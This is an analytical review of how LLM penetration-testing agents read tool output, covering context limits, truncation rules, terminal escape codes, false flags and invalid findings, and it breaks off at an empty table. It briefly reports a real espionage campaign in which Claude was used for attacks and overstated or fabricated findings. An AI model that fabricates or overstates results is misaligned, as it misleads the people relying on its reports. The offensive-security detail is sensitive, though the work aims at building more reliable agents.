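Deng and colleagues regard limited context windows as a temporary problem. The first PENTESTGPT had a module that summarised tool output to save space, and they argue that million-token windows largely remove the need for it. They also found that the choice of framework mattered less with a better model. On the 104 web challenges, the five systems they tested scored between 27 and 39 per cent with GPT-4o and between 40 and 49 per cent with GPT-5. But GPT-5 is better than GPT-4o in many ways, so this result doesn't show how much a larger window helps.

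The same paper classes context forgetting as a problem that persists as models improve. A large context window can hold a password, but the model may still fail to use it 50 turns later. Deng and colleagues therefore store hosts, services and passwords in a database outside the context and give the model only the entries relevant to its current step. With GPT-5.2, adding this database raised their agent's score on the web challenges from 77 to 85 per cent. The agent also compromised 12 practice machines instead of 11, and four hosts on the Windows network instead of three.

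This experiment is weaker evidence against large windows than it first appears, because it did not include an agent that kept its whole history in one. The basic agent, to which the researchers added components one by one, used a sliding window, which drops the oldest text as new text arrives. The gain therefore shows that saving facts can be better than discarding them. The large benefit on the web challenges is also odd, since the full system needed a median of only 12 model calls to attempt one. Such short runs leave little time for forgetting, so the database may have helped in some other way, perhaps by giving the model a tidier context.

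Peng and colleagues give memory management more weight, but many of the problems they found came from harnesses that used very little of the context window. H-Pentest summarised its history once it exceeded 6,400 tokens, about 3 per cent of a 200,000-token window. CHYing kept only the last ten messages when it compressed its context. H-Pentest scored 48 out of 130 and CHYing scored 40, well behind the two general coding agents, which used the same model. A larger window would not have helped H-Pentest without a higher threshold. These scores don't isolate the effect of memory, because the frameworks also differed in tools, prompts and planning.

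Challenge 022 in the survey shows how a better model can make up for a simple design. The agent had to combine weaknesses that it might discover many steps apart, and only 5 of 30 runs with DeepSeek succeeded. Two of the successful frameworks, LuaN1ao and SickHackShark, explicitly recorded their findings and returned them to the model in later steps. Three single-agent frameworks without such a record failed with DeepSeek but reliably solved the challenge with Claude Opus 4.6. Peng and colleagues attribute this to stronger reasoning across steps. The result supports Deng and colleagues' view that better models make some workarounds unnecessary, although the improvement may have had nothing to do with the size of the context window.

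*Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents* (Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues, February 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. It compared two versions of an agent that used GPT-5.1 Codex mini, which has a 400,000-token window. One version worked in a single context. The other handed over to a fresh agent, with a written account of the work so far, when its context exceeded 30,000 tokens or when it chose to. Each version attempted 11 practice targets twice. The version with handovers solved four targets in each run, and the single-context version solved three in each. Over both runs, each version solved a total of five distinct targets.

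A difference of one target per run is too small to show that shorter contexts work better. But the agent with handovers did at least as well while using a small part of its context window, and its average cost per target fell from $1.02 to $0.69. The savings came from failed attempts. Successful attempts cost more, $0.37 instead of $0.27, and took about 20 more turns, which Vangeli and colleagues attribute to information lost in the handovers.

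Evidence from outside security also suggests that forgetting is a separate problem from the general decline in performance as context grows. In *FronTalk*'s (2026) long programming conversations, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled contexts that could exceed 100,000 tokens relatively well but still forgot earlier work. Claude 4 Sonnet did better in a small sample when the researchers shortened its context, even to 10,000 tokens.

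More history can also help. In *LifelongAgentBench*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model records of its own earlier successes. With 64 records, its success rate on database tasks rose from 19 to 78 per cent. On operating-system tasks, it rose from 43 to 50 per cent with four records but fell to 42 per cent with 32.

Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and uses its own notes to improve its work. According to Agentpedia, the model's context window holds one million tokens, so tasks that long cannot fit in it. Success must then depend partly on what the notes or the harness preserve, as Peng and colleagues would expect.

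Deng and colleagues are right that window size is no longer a serious obstacle to reading the 40-host scan for an agent with a current model, although an unrestricted fuzzing tool can still overflow any window. It is less certain that the model would notice line 1,012. Tests of newer models measure how well the models answer a question or trace connections, whereas the agent would have to recognise one outdated service among 2,000 lines without being told to look for it.

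## What is lost when long output is cut to a fixed limit?

Truncation cuts output to a fixed size by position, regardless of content. It needs no model call and takes almost no computing time, and a size limit would have prevented the overflow in challenge 088. But the harness discards text before any model reads it, so the agent sees a tool's important lines only if they fall in the part that is kept.

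### Where the common rules cut

The simplest rule keeps the start of the output. Pydantic's *Tool Output Limits*, part of the documentation for a Python library for building agents, recommends this for headers and schemas (descriptions of how data is laid out), which come first. The rule works badly for programs that print their results last. A debugger shows its startup text before it shows a crash, strace lists shared-library loading before anything the program does with its input, and most logs put the newest entry at the bottom.

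Keeping only the start of the output can also remove every error message. The small harness on Docs.rs places error output after normal output and then keeps the first 30,000 bytes of the combined text. If a command prints more normal output than that before it fails, the harness cuts the error output that explains the failure. Anthropic's sample code joins the two outputs in the same order, so a developer who also used its sample limit of 100 lines would have the same problem.

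Other harnesses keep the end of the output. Pydantic recommends this for build and test output, where errors usually come last, and the coding agent described in GitCode's *Bash tool runtime* holds the last 50 kilobytes of a command's output in memory. With a port scan, this rule drops the hosts listed first. It can also separate findings from their labels. Nmap prints a host's address once, above its table of ports, so a cut inside the table leaves ports without their host's address.

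Pydantic's default truncation is a compromise that keeps both ends of the output. This works well for a command that begins with a header and finishes with a result or an error, but poorly for long lists, because most of the entries are in the middle. A directory enumeration tool can find the one useful folder at any point in its list of guesses. A web page's source often starts and ends with scripts, and a login form or a revealing comment is likely to be between them.

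Some harnesses limit output by lines instead of characters, which can cut far too much or far too little, depending on how long the lines are. A hundred lines of the invented 40-host scan cover only two hosts. But minifying JavaScript removes all unnecessary spaces and line breaks, which can put a whole program on one line. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (2026) gives the example of a file read that returns 200,000 tokens of minified JavaScript. A limit of 100 lines might not shorten it at all.

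A harness can also drop old messages from the agent's history. Reconnaissance comes at the beginning of a penetration test, so its results are the first dropped.

No single truncation rule suits every tool, and Pydantic lets developers choose one for each. Its example keeps the start of file reads and the end of shell output. Per-tool rules help less when a hacking agent runs Nmap, curl and gdb through the same shell tool, because the harness will treat all three alike unless someone has written code to check the command.

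### The HackSynth experiment

*HackSynth* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2024) measured how the size of the limit affects an agent's success. The experiment dates from December 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. In each step, one model call wrote a command and another updated a running summary with the result. The summariser received only the first N characters of each command's output, and the researchers varied N.

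Muzsai and colleagues ran the agent with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini, on 120 challenges from picoCTF and 80 from OverTheWire, two websites where people practise hacking. On picoCTF, the agent solved more challenges as the limit increased from 0 to 250 characters, and fewer beyond that. They suggest that shorter extracts left out information the agent needed, while longer ones filled the summaries with unnecessary detail.

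Raising the limit helped less on OverTheWire. Every challenge there requires curl or ssh, a program for logging in to another computer, and the output of both commands begins with boilerplate, so a short extract could consist largely of connection messages. The researchers chose a limit of 500 characters for OverTheWire and 250 for picoCTF, although they noted that the longer extracts also made the models lose focus.

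Reducing N from 500 to 100 saved little money because it lowered total token use by less than 5 per cent. Muzsai and colleagues attribute this to the models writing summaries of about the same length however much text they were given. HackSynth's design also limits the saving, because its summariser reads each output only once. Removing 400 characters therefore saves about 100 tokens per step, or 2,000 over the maximum of 20 steps. A harness that keeps raw output in the context would save those 100 tokens again with every later request.

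The best limit, 250 characters, is not a reliable guide for current agents. It covers only about four lines of the invented scan. In an Nmap report on a single host, the opening lines, which include the version, time and address, take up roughly 180 characters, leaving room for two or three ports. The version of Phi-3-mini that the researchers used in their later comparison has a context window of about 4,000 tokens, which must hold the instructions, the summary and the new output. Current models often have at least 50 times as much room. The best limit also differed between the two websites, even with the same models.

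A limit of 250 characters may not have been best even for the stronger models of 2024. Muzsai and colleagues chose the limits with the two small models, then used those limits to compare eight models. GPT-4o solved the most challenges, 41 of 120 on picoCTF and 32 of 80 on OverTheWire, but they did not report results for it with longer extracts. The problem with boilerplate is more likely to persist, because it comes from the tools, and even a better model cannot recover a password that the harness removed to make room for a welcome message.

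### AutoPentest's rule and the 40-host scan

*AutoPentest*, which used GPT-4o, cuts shell output longer than 30,000 characters to its first and last 3,000 characters to avoid overflowing the context window or making unusually expensive requests.

The invented scan has 120,000 characters, so this rule would keep 5 per cent of it. At 60 characters a line, the agent would receive the first 50 lines and the last 50, which are the entries for the first and fortieth hosts. It would lose the entries for the other 38 hosts, including line 1,012.

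Would the agent do better if the scan contained more than one useful line? Suppose there are ten, any one of which would be enough, and that they fall at random and independently of each other. If the harness keeps a share f of the text, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − f)^10

With f at 0.05, this chance is about 40 per cent, so the agent would miss all ten lines about 60 per cent of the time. Real findings tend to cluster, which lowers the chance. If all ten lines describe the same host, and that host is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the chance falls to 2 in 40, or 5 per cent.

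The table applies this calculation to several limits. It covers only the text each rule keeps, not any copy the harness saves elsewhere.

| Rule | What remains of the scan | Share kept | Chance that at least one of ten scattered lines survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 characters (Muzsai and colleagues) | About four lines | 0.2% | 2% |
| First 100 lines (Anthropic's sample code) | Hosts 1 and 2 | 5% | 40% |
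| First and last 3,000 characters (*AutoPentest*) | Hosts 1 and 40 | 5% | 40% |
| First 30,000 bytes (Docs.rs) | Hosts 1 to 10 | 25% | 94% |
| Last 50 kilobytes (GitCode) | Roughly hosts 24 to 40 | About 42% | Over 99% |

None of these rules keeps line 1,012. A rule that keeps the start would need a limit of about 61,000 characters to reach it. A rule that keeps equal amounts from both ends would need almost 119,000, or 99 per cent of the scan, because the line is close to the middle.

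AutoPentest's rule also has an abrupt threshold. A scan of ten such hosts comes to exactly 30,000 characters and reaches the agent in full. With an eleventh host, the output exceeds the limit and the agent receives the entries for only two hosts. The agent could scan the 40 hosts in four groups of ten and read everything, but only if it knew about the limit.

This example is more extreme than AutoPentest's normal work, because the system tests one machine at a time and its first Nmap scan enters the agents' context separately, along with any known vulnerabilities in the services found. Truncation is more likely to affect a long directory listing or the source of a large web page. The paper reports that AutoPentest completed 15 to 25 per cent of the sub-tasks on three practice machines, but it doesn't measure how often truncation contributed to the failures.

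### When the model doesn't know about the cut

A missing line does the most damage if the model treats its absence as a finding. Suppose there is an even chance that the lab network contains one outdated service, and that it is equally likely to appear on any line. If the agent reads the whole scan and sees no such service, it can rule one out, assuming that the scanner worked and the model overlooked nothing. If the agent sees only a share f of the lines and finds nothing, the probability that the service exists is still

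(1 − f) / (2 − f)

When AutoPentest's rule keeps 5 per cent of the output, this probability is about 49 per cent. The agent has learned almost nothing, but a model that treats this excerpt as the whole scan will estimate the probability as near zero. It may then report that the network is secure or turn to a less promising attack.

Tian Pan's *Silent Tool Truncation*, a blog post from May 2026, contrasts language models with ordinary software. A program that expects a complete data file usually stops with an error when it receives half of one, whereas a language model fills the gaps and gives an answer. The post is an argument and not a study. It mentions teams finding that 12 per cent of their tool calls have lost text, but gives no data for the figure. The mechanism is still plausible, and the post usefully points out that a team will discover this error only if some of its test cases have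 the decisive information beyond the limit.

The text that remains after a cut may show that something is missing. An Nmap report ends with a line giving the number of addresses scanned and the number of hosts that responded. An agent that reads "40 hosts up" below the entries for only two hosts has good reason to suspect that the output was cut. The agent sees this line only if the harness keeps the end of the output.

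Removing the middle can also create false information. Suppose the entry for the fortieth host were longer than 3,000 characters, so that the last part of the observation began inside its table of ports. The address above the table would be gone, and the ports would directly follow the entry for the first host. Without a marker at the join, the model could easily assign them to the first host. This is worse than a missing line, because the agent would have apparent evidence for attacking a service that host doesn't run.

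### Announcing the cut

A harness can avoid some of these errors by adding a notice. The harness on Docs.rs appends "(output truncated)", which doesn't indicate how much text is missing. Anthropic's sample code includes the total number of lines in its notice. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the file-reading tool in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, returns the first page of an overlong file with a "PARTIAL view" notice showing how much of the file the model has received, with instructions for requesting more. Claude Code's search for file names stops at 100 results and marks the list as incomplete.

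Shortening output can also make totals misleading. Claude Code can count how often a pattern occurs in each file and add up the results. Before version 2.1.208, the total covered only the files left after the list was shortened, so a partial count looked like a complete one. The total now includes every match, even when the list is shortened.

HackSynth cuts command output to a fixed limit, but none of its published prompts mentions the limit. Under the picoCTF prompts, the summariser must write a comprehensive history that leaves out no important details, although it often couldn't have seen those details because they had been cut.

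Pan points out that a truncation notice inside the output is ordinary text, which the model can ignore, and would prefer a separate field that records the truncation. Anthropic's documentation doesn't include figures on how often its models act on these notices. Judging by the probability calculation, notices could be valuable, since a model told that it has seen only 5 per cent of a scan has no reason to conclude anything about the rest. But the agent also needs a way to get the missing text, such as scanning fewer hosts at a time or opening a saved copy.

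Software other than the harness may also shorten the text. Pan describes a reported fault in Claude Code in which tool responses of 8,000 characters appeared as snippets of about 700. One cause was a limit in the software that collected a program's output. The full response was in a temporary file on the user's computer, but the model never received it. A trace viewer can also shorten the text on the screen when the model has received all of it. An analyst who searches the viewer for line 1,012 could wrongly conclude that the line never reached the model.

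### Cuts that break the format

Many security tools can output JSON, a text format that places named values inside nested brackets. According to Pydantic, truncating JSON makes it invalid because the closing brackets are missing. A parser that receives the truncated text will probably reject it, and somebody will notice the error, but a language model can read the fragment and continue as if nothing were wrong.

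A model's ability to read a broken file can be useful, since the complete records before the cut may still be accurate. The record at the cut is more dangerous because a port number of 8443 can become 84, and a version number can lose its last digits and look like a different release. Pydantic's library avoids this by saving or summarising structured results in preference to cutting them. A harness could also cut only between complete records and report how many it left out, but it would first have to recognise the format.

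Even plain text can break if the harness counts bytes, because most characters outside the basic English set take up two or more bytes and a cut can fall inside one. The agent on GitCode moves its cut to the nearest safe boundary. The Docs.rs harness uses a standard function of the Rust programming language that stops the program with an error if the cut falls inside a character, so a single accented letter at the cut could cause the whole result to be lost.

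### Default limits in current coding agents

General coding agents matter here because people can use them for hacking with little adaptation. The two in Peng and colleagues' survey outscored most of the specialised frameworks. General coding agents' default output limits were designed mainly for programming, where the output is often a test report or a build log.

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* described a single limit for shell output, and the harness removed the middle of anything longer. Claude Code now treats successful and failed commands differently. If a command succeeds, the model receives up to about 30,000 characters of output. If the output is longer, the model receives a short preview from the start and the location of a file with the rest. If a command fails, the limit is about 10,000 characters, and for longer output the model receives an excerpt from the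 start and end, without a file location.

The exit code therefore determines whether the agent can still find line 1,012. The line is in the saved file if the scan succeeds, but if it fails, the agent gets about 8 per cent of the text and no saved copy. Claude Code treats an exit code of 1 as a failure except for a short list of commands that includes grep, find and diff. If a scanner returned 1 because of something harmless, such as a single host that didn't respond, the agent would lose most of a useful report. Pydantic's library, by contrast, never shortens an error that a tool raises, so that the model has everything it needs to recover.

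The excerpt from a failed command may not include the end of the output. Claude Code takes the excerpt from a "read-back window", which holds 30,000 characters by default. The documentation doesn't specify which part of a longer output this window covers. If it covers the beginning, the excerpt from the 40-host scan would end at the tenth host.

Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists a setting, `BASH_MAX_OUTPUT_LENGTH`, that can enlarge the read-back window to 150,000 characters, more than the length of the whole scan. But a successful result of more than about 30,000 characters would still reach the model as a preview and a file location. A newer setting, `bashOutputMaxChars`, controls how much the model receives directly and can be as high as 128,000. That would let all 120,000 characters through, but the model would still have to find the line among the other 1,999.

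Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, measures its limit in tokens. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* shows an example limit of 12,000 tokens per tool output, or about 40 per cent of the invented scan. If no limit is set, Codex uses a default that depends on the model or preset. Pan gives a different limit, 10 kibibytes or 256 lines, whichever comes first. Pan's figures may describe an earlier version, and OpenAI's documentation is the better guide to the current settings.

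Daniel Vaughan reports that Codex applied one token limit to every tool call until version 0.152.0. Developers can now set separate limits for tools connected through MCP, a standard interface between models and outside software. These limits don't apply to shell commands, so an agent that runs its scanners that way gains little from the change.

When a result reaches 10,000 characters, the default threshold, Pydantic's library saves it in full and truncates it only if saving fails. Both this library and Claude Code now truncate mainly as a fallback or to make a preview, at least for successful commands, which is better than discarding the rest. The agent still has to decide from the preview whether to open the saved file. A preview of the 40-host scan would show up-to-date services on their usual ports, which would give the agent little reason to read further.

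### CHYing's ten-message window

The history still grows when each result is limited, so some harnesses also drop whole messages. CHYing, for example, kept only the latest ten, which cover five turns if each turn has one message for the command and another for the observation. Limiting the number of messages doesn't reliably limit the history's size, because a message can contain a short error or an entire scan.

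Peng and colleagues found that CHYing clearly repeated its own operations in complex challenges. They attribute this to the message window, which discarded clues from the early stages of a test. The window also discarded the record of what the agent had already tried. An agent that has lost the record of a failed login can follow the same reasoning and try it again. CHYing's developers had written a tool for recording successful findings but never made it available to any of the framework's agents, so the agents had no reliable way to keep a discovery outside the window.

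CHYing also asked a planning agent for new suggestions every three rounds, or whenever it detected a loop. According to Peng and colleagues, this didn't solve the problem because CHYing could not retain the suggestions and keep using them.

CHYing earned 22 of 36 possible points on easy challenges, 18 of 54 on medium ones and none of the 40 on hard ones. These scores are weak evidence that the message window made the framework forget early findings. Forgetting would hurt more on harder challenges, which usually take more steps, but seven of the 13 frameworks scored nothing on the hard ones, including CyberStrike, whose context never grew long enough to trigger compression. CHYing had other faults too. It didn't look for hidden directories in its opening scan, and it rarely called the agent that could use ordinary security tools. The logs are better evidence, because they show the agent repeating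 work it had already done.

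## Why do escape codes, unfamiliar formats and misleading strings cause false readings?

An agent can misread a tool's output even when it receives every line. Many programs format their output for a person looking at a screen, and it can lose meaning when it reaches a model as plain text. Other output is easy to read but can be mistaken for something else, such as a flag or a successful login.

### What programs send to a terminal

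An escape code is a character sequence that tells a terminal to change colour, move the cursor or redraw part of the screen. It starts with an invisible escape character, which the example below shows as ESC. Suppose the scanner in the invented 40-host example prints the outdated service on line 1,012 in bold red on yellow. A person at a terminal would see these words in colour:

`8081/tcp open http OldServer 1.2`

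The model could receive this:

`ESC[1;31;103m8081/tcp open http OldServer 1.2ESC[0m`

The visible text has 32 characters, and the codes add 15. At the rate for prose, the codes would lengthen the line from 8 tokens to about 12. But they consist of digits and punctuation, so each character could take almost a whole token, as in the string "_0x50e6", and the line would then take about 23 tokens. If the scanner coloured all 2,000 lines this way, the codes would add between 7,500 and 30,000 tokens to a scan that otherwise takes about 30,000. They would also count towards any character limit, so AutoPentest's rule would keep 40 lines from each end of the scan instead of 50.

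Progress bars can use far more tokens. A program updates a bar by returning the cursor to the start of the line and overwriting the old version. A person sees one line, but the captured text contains every version. An 80-character bar that changes ten times a second for ten minutes produces 480,000 characters, or about 120,000 tokens. If the harness keeps only the start of this output, the agent may see the bar stop at 37 per cent and conclude that the scan never finished.

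Raw output from full-screen programs is even harder to follow. The terminal recordings in *Neural Computers* (2026) include disk-partition editors and dashboards with several moving bars. Such programs often redraw only the parts of the screen that change. When a port's status changes from "open" to "closed", the program may send only a screen position and the new word, so nothing next to that word in the captured text identifies the port or the host.

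Compiled programs and memory contents include raw bytes that don't represent characters. A harness that treats them as text may replace every invalid byte with the same symbol, so the hexadecimal values 80 and ff would look identical. The agent then could not recover a memory address from the output. A hexadecimal dump preserves the values but needs at least two characters for each byte.

Many programs turn off colours and progress bars when they are not writing to a terminal, so a harness that just collects their output will often get clean text. But some interactive programs work properly only if the harness provides a pseudo-terminal, which imitates a real terminal, and programs will then usually send escape codes.

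### Removing the codes

A harness can delete escape codes with a few lines of code. This saves tokens and usually makes the output easier to read, but it can join text that the codes kept apart. If a program prints "22" in one column and moves the cursor before printing "80" in the next, deleting the cursor movement leaves "2280". That looks like a valid port number, and nothing in the text shows that it is wrong.

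Colour can also carry information that the words don't repeat. LinPEAS is a script that searches a Linux machine for ways to gain higher privileges. According to *How to Use LinPEAS*, a guide from the security-training company HackerDNA, the script uses colour to rank its findings by how likely they are to be exploitable. The guide recommends starting with the red-on-yellow lines, which it describes as 95 per cent confidence findings. Once a harness removes the colours, those lines look like all the others.

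Losing the colours matters more because LinPEAS output is long. In *AI-Augmented Ethical Hacking* (2024), a person ran LinPEAS and pasted its output into ChatGPT in portions because input length was limited at the time. That person could still see the colours and decide what to paste first. An agent that receives the stripped text has to redo the ranking that the script had already shown in colour, though a capable model may do this well.

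The harness could instead replace each colour code with a word, such as "red". The words would use tokens too, but a developer who knows which colours are meaningful could limit them to the lines where those colours appear. Deleting the codes may also save less money than the token count suggests. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) measured the cost of running Claude Code on paired coding tasks with and without tools that shorten its input. The most aggressive setup reduced tool-output tokens by 38.4 per cent but raised the cost by 6.8 per cent. Compression could lead the agent to retrieve more information, run more tests or take more turns. Deleting colour codes is much milder, but it could have a similar effect if the agent has to investigate dozens of findings that the colours had already ranked.

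### What a terminal emulator keeps and loses

A terminal emulator carries out the escape codes as a real terminal would, and the harness can copy the resulting screen as text. A progress bar becomes one line again, and "22" and "80" return to their own columns. Some agents read all their output this way. For example, *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) prompts its agent to send keystrokes, choose how long to wait and then read the current screen.

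Text copied from a terminal usually has no colours or other styling. *Can LLMs Test Terminal User Interfaces?* (Peng, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file manager that marks the selected file only by inverting its colours. The plain text lists every file but doesn't show which one will open when the agent presses Enter. An agent that guesses wrong will open another file and may mistake its contents for those of the file it wanted.

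The screen also has a fixed size, commonly 24 rows, so after the 40-host scan it would show at most the last 24 of 2,000 lines, about half of the entry for the fortieth host. Copying only the screen therefore cuts more from long output than most truncation rules do. Many emulators keep a history of lines that have scrolled off the top, but the harness has to request it. The history may not include text that the program overwrote, such as an error message that appeared for a second before the next redraw.

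A screen doesn't clearly separate one command's results from another's either. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) lists what is missing when an agent works through tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions running and can copy their screens, including an exit code for each command and a reliable way to connect a test result with the file tested. Developers can have each command print a marker when it finishes, but a terminal normally displays what the agent types as well as what the command prints. The marker may appear on the screen in the typed command before the command has finished, and an agent that looks only for the marker could stop waiting too early.

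The screen can still be better evidence than an exit code. When Peng, Bissyandé and colleagues tested 197 full-screen applications, they recorded 1,033 apparent crashes but judged only 179 to be real application faults. The test software caused many of the others, and some programs had just printed instructions and exited. The researchers used code to search the final screens for crash messages, and two of them checked the 233 unclear cases by hand. An agent that relied on exit codes alone would have reported several false crashes for every real one.

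### Has anyone measured the effect?

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Beyond Task Completion*. They gave agents 84 tasks in 15 full-screen terminal programs and varied how the agents received the screen. One version was plain text, and another added tags for text and background colours. Two DeepSeek models attempted every task three times with each version, for a total of 252 attempts per model and version.

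| Model | Successful with plain text | Successful with colour tags | Reasoning tokens per task, plain text | Reasoning tokens per task, colour tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.9% | 84.1% | 18,290 | 15,030 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.3% | 84.1% | 23,540 | 16,640 |

The difference in success is three attempts for the larger model and two for the smaller one. The models also used fewer reasoning tokens with the tags, but the confidence intervals for all these differences include zero. A third version showed the screen as an image and had a success rate of 68.3 per cent. It used a different model, so the image may not have caused the lower score.

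This is reasonable evidence that colour adds little on average in ordinary terminal programs. It is weak evidence about LinPEAS, because the tasks didn't involve hacking and an average over 84 of them can hide a large benefit in the few where the answer depends on colour. Every text version came from an emulator, so the experiment didn't test how well a model reads raw escape codes.

Nobody seems to have published how often raw escape codes change a hacking agent's decisions, although the number of tokens they add is easy to calculate. Error analyses of other terminal agents don't fill this gap. *Terminal-World* (2026) describes agents that overflowed their context, got stuck in interactive prompts or finished too early because they trusted superficial feedback, but it has no category for control codes. *ReTerm* (2026) groups misread checks with missing and inadequate ones.

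### Errors in unfamiliar formats

One program reports an error as a sentence, another as a number, and a third as a normal-looking page with the word "failed" near the bottom. An agent has to recognise the error and then work out whether its own command, the tool or the target caused it. "Access denied", for example, could mean that a password is wrong, that an account lacks permission or that a firewall has blocked the request.

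Huang and colleagues observed models that kept issuing malformed commands even when corrective feedback was available. These errors led to misinterpreted tools and access-denied responses. The researchers don't report a separate count of the errors. Their models included GPT-4, so the observation may not apply to current agents.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports more favourable results from runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 operated ServiceNow, a business-software platform, almost entirely through curl. Successful and failed tasks had similar rates of errors from the platform, curl and the shell, which suggests that the agent usually recovered from them. However, the agent worked with only one platform, through an interface intended for other software. A hacking agent meets unfamiliar systems whose owners have no reason to make error messages helpful to it.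 The comparison also counts recognisable errors, whereas the most dangerous errors for a hacking agent look like successes.

Contradictory messages can make an agent work harder even when it reaches the correct answer. In one task that Hu and colleagues examined, the agent had to find the user accounts in a database. One version of the program showed them in a clean table, while another showed them next to a red "unknown command" message. The agent succeeded in all three attempts with each version, but with the error message it used an average of 21,700 reasoning tokens instead of 3,000 and pressed 67 keys instead of 17. The two versions were separate programs, so other differences may have contributed.

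A mistake about the target's technology can be more damaging. In challenge 022 of the survey by Peng and colleagues, the framework LuaN1ao misidentified a Python application as PHP during its first failed attempt. It later identified the need to combine two weaknesses, but its attack was based on the wrong language and failed. The survey doesn't identify the text that led to the mistake, so the cause could be a misread response or an unsupported guess.

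### False flags

Peng and colleagues found the 28 false flags in 15 of the 22 challenges. The 13 frameworks produced a false flag in 5 per cent of the possible pairings of a framework with an easy challenge, 14 per cent with a medium one and 12 per cent with a hard one. The rate may have been lowest on easy challenges because an agent that can't find the real flag has more time to come across a convincing substitute.

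Challenge 028 was one of the two challenges with the most cases. The base64 string on its home page decodes to "I'm_a_Script_Kiddie" in curly brackets, and several agents submitted the result as the flag. Peng and colleagues name three frameworks that produced false flags on this challenge, but their table lists a fourth, H-Pentest. The agents received the text intact and decoded it correctly, but they treated a string that looked like a flag as proof that they had broken in.

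In Challenge 022, SickHackShark's agent uploaded test text containing a flag it had made up, to see whether the server would process it. The server processed the text and returned the made-up flag, which the agent mistook for the real one. The agent had already found how to combine the two weaknesses, so it would probably have solved the challenge without this mistake.

These two errors need different checks. If real flags always start with the word "flag", a format check would reject the decoded string from challenge 028, which has only the brackets, but it would accept the test text, which had the expected form. To catch the test text, the harness could search the agent's earlier commands for the submitted string and see whether the agent wrote it itself instead of finding it on the target.

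Stronger models also made the first error, so Peng and colleagues conclude that misjudged strings can occur in any framework and are hard to avoid completely. These strings caused most of the false flags and the frameworks' own code caused the rest, but the survey doesn't give exact proportions.

Submitting a false flag on a practice target is relatively harmless, because the organisers know the right answer and can reject a wrong one. On a company's network, nobody has a list of correct findings to check against, so a false one may go into the final report unless somebody tries to reproduce it.

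### False positives on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents and ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own system, ARTEMIS, has a supervising agent that assigns tasks to other agents and a separate module that checks whether findings are relevant and reproducible. They ran one version of ARTEMIS with GPT-5 and another with several models, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI.

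| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 (97%) |

Overall, 14 of the agents' 41 findings were invalid, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. The numbers are small and the models are from 2025, so the table is weak evidence of how accurate current agents are, but it shows that even a system with a checking module can submit false findings.

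In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default credentials because the server answered "200 OK". That status means only that the server handled a request successfully. After each failed attempt, the server had redirected ARTEMIS to the login page and returned "200 OK" for that page. A person using a browser would have seen the login form again and known that the password was wrong.

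Software can report success at several levels during a single login. By default, curl returns an exit code of zero when it receives a reply, even if the reply is an error page. The HTTP status code describes how the server handled the request. Only the content of the page, or what the agent can do next, shows whether the agent is logged in. Comparing the response with one for a deliberately wrong password would have shown that the login had failed, because the two would have looked the same.

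Lin and colleagues don't report how many of the invalid findings came from misread responses. They expect agents that can operate a graphical interface to avoid many of these problems. But working from text helped ARTEMIS in one case. The professionals gave up on an old server-management page because modern browsers wouldn't load it, while both versions of ARTEMIS found a weakness there. An agent limited to a browser might have missed it too.

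### Misread or invented?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes false findings in a real attack. A group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, so the attackers had to check its results. Some credentials it claimed to have obtained didn't work, and some supposedly critical discoveries were public information.

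In these examples, Claude may have mistaken an ordinary string for a password, misread a response as a successful login, as ARTEMIS did, or made up the credentials. It may have read the public information accurately but misjudged its importance. Anthropic published no traces or counts that would distinguish these possibilities.

The report is also a year old, so it can't show how often newer models make such errors. The setting is still relevant, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the autonomous methods used in this campaign have since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

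The false login and the two false flags in challenges 022 and 028 are clearer cases of misreading, because the misleading text was in the tool output. Peng and colleagues call all false flags "hallucinations", but many people also use that word for text the model invented. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) lists hallucinations and ignored outputs as separate failures. One of its proposed remedies, asking the model to analyse the latest output before it acts, targets ignored outputs but not hallucinations.

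A harness could require the agent to quote the exact line that supports each finding, then search the saved tool output for that line. This would catch a password the model had invented, because the search would find nothing, but it would miss the false report of a login, because "200 OK" really was in the server's response. To catch that error, the agent or a separate checker has to test the claim itself, for example by opening a page that only a logged-in user can see.

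## How do agents read empty output, hangs and failed commands?

A harness can require an agent to quote the line that supports a finding, but an agent that finds nothing often has no line to quote. Many security tools print a result only when they detect a flaw, so a test that ran and found nothing can return the same empty string as a test that never ran. A silent failure is a command that fails without any sign of the problem. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, uses the term "silent amplification" for what happens when an agent treats partial output as complete evidence and a minor gap in that output becomes a serious error.

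### Seven causes of a blank result

Suppose the agent in the invented lab network has noticed the outdated service on the twenty-first host. It tests the service for a known flaw and gets no output. The table lists seven possible causes and how to tell them apart in most cases, although programs differ in their exit codes and in where they print errors. Truncation can also remove a result, but that happens after the tool has finished.

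| What happened | Exit code | Error output | Elapsed time | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
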